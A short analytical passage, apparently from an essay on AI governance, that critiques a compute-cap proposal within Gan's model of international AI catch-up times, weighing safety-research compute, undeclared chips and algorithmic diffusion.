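A cap on compute probably has drawbacks that the model leaves out. In Gan's equations, safety research depends on the share of compute a country devotes to it, not the amount, so freezing the number of chips does not slow it. In practice, some safety experiments need a lot of compute. The cap would also have to cover undeclared chips, because a follower that secretly added them would shorten its catch-up time while inspectors believed it was fixed. Better algorithms would shorten it too, without any new chips. Gan finds that halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, about as much as freezing compute does, so a country that wants more warning has as much reason to protect its research as to count its rival's chips.
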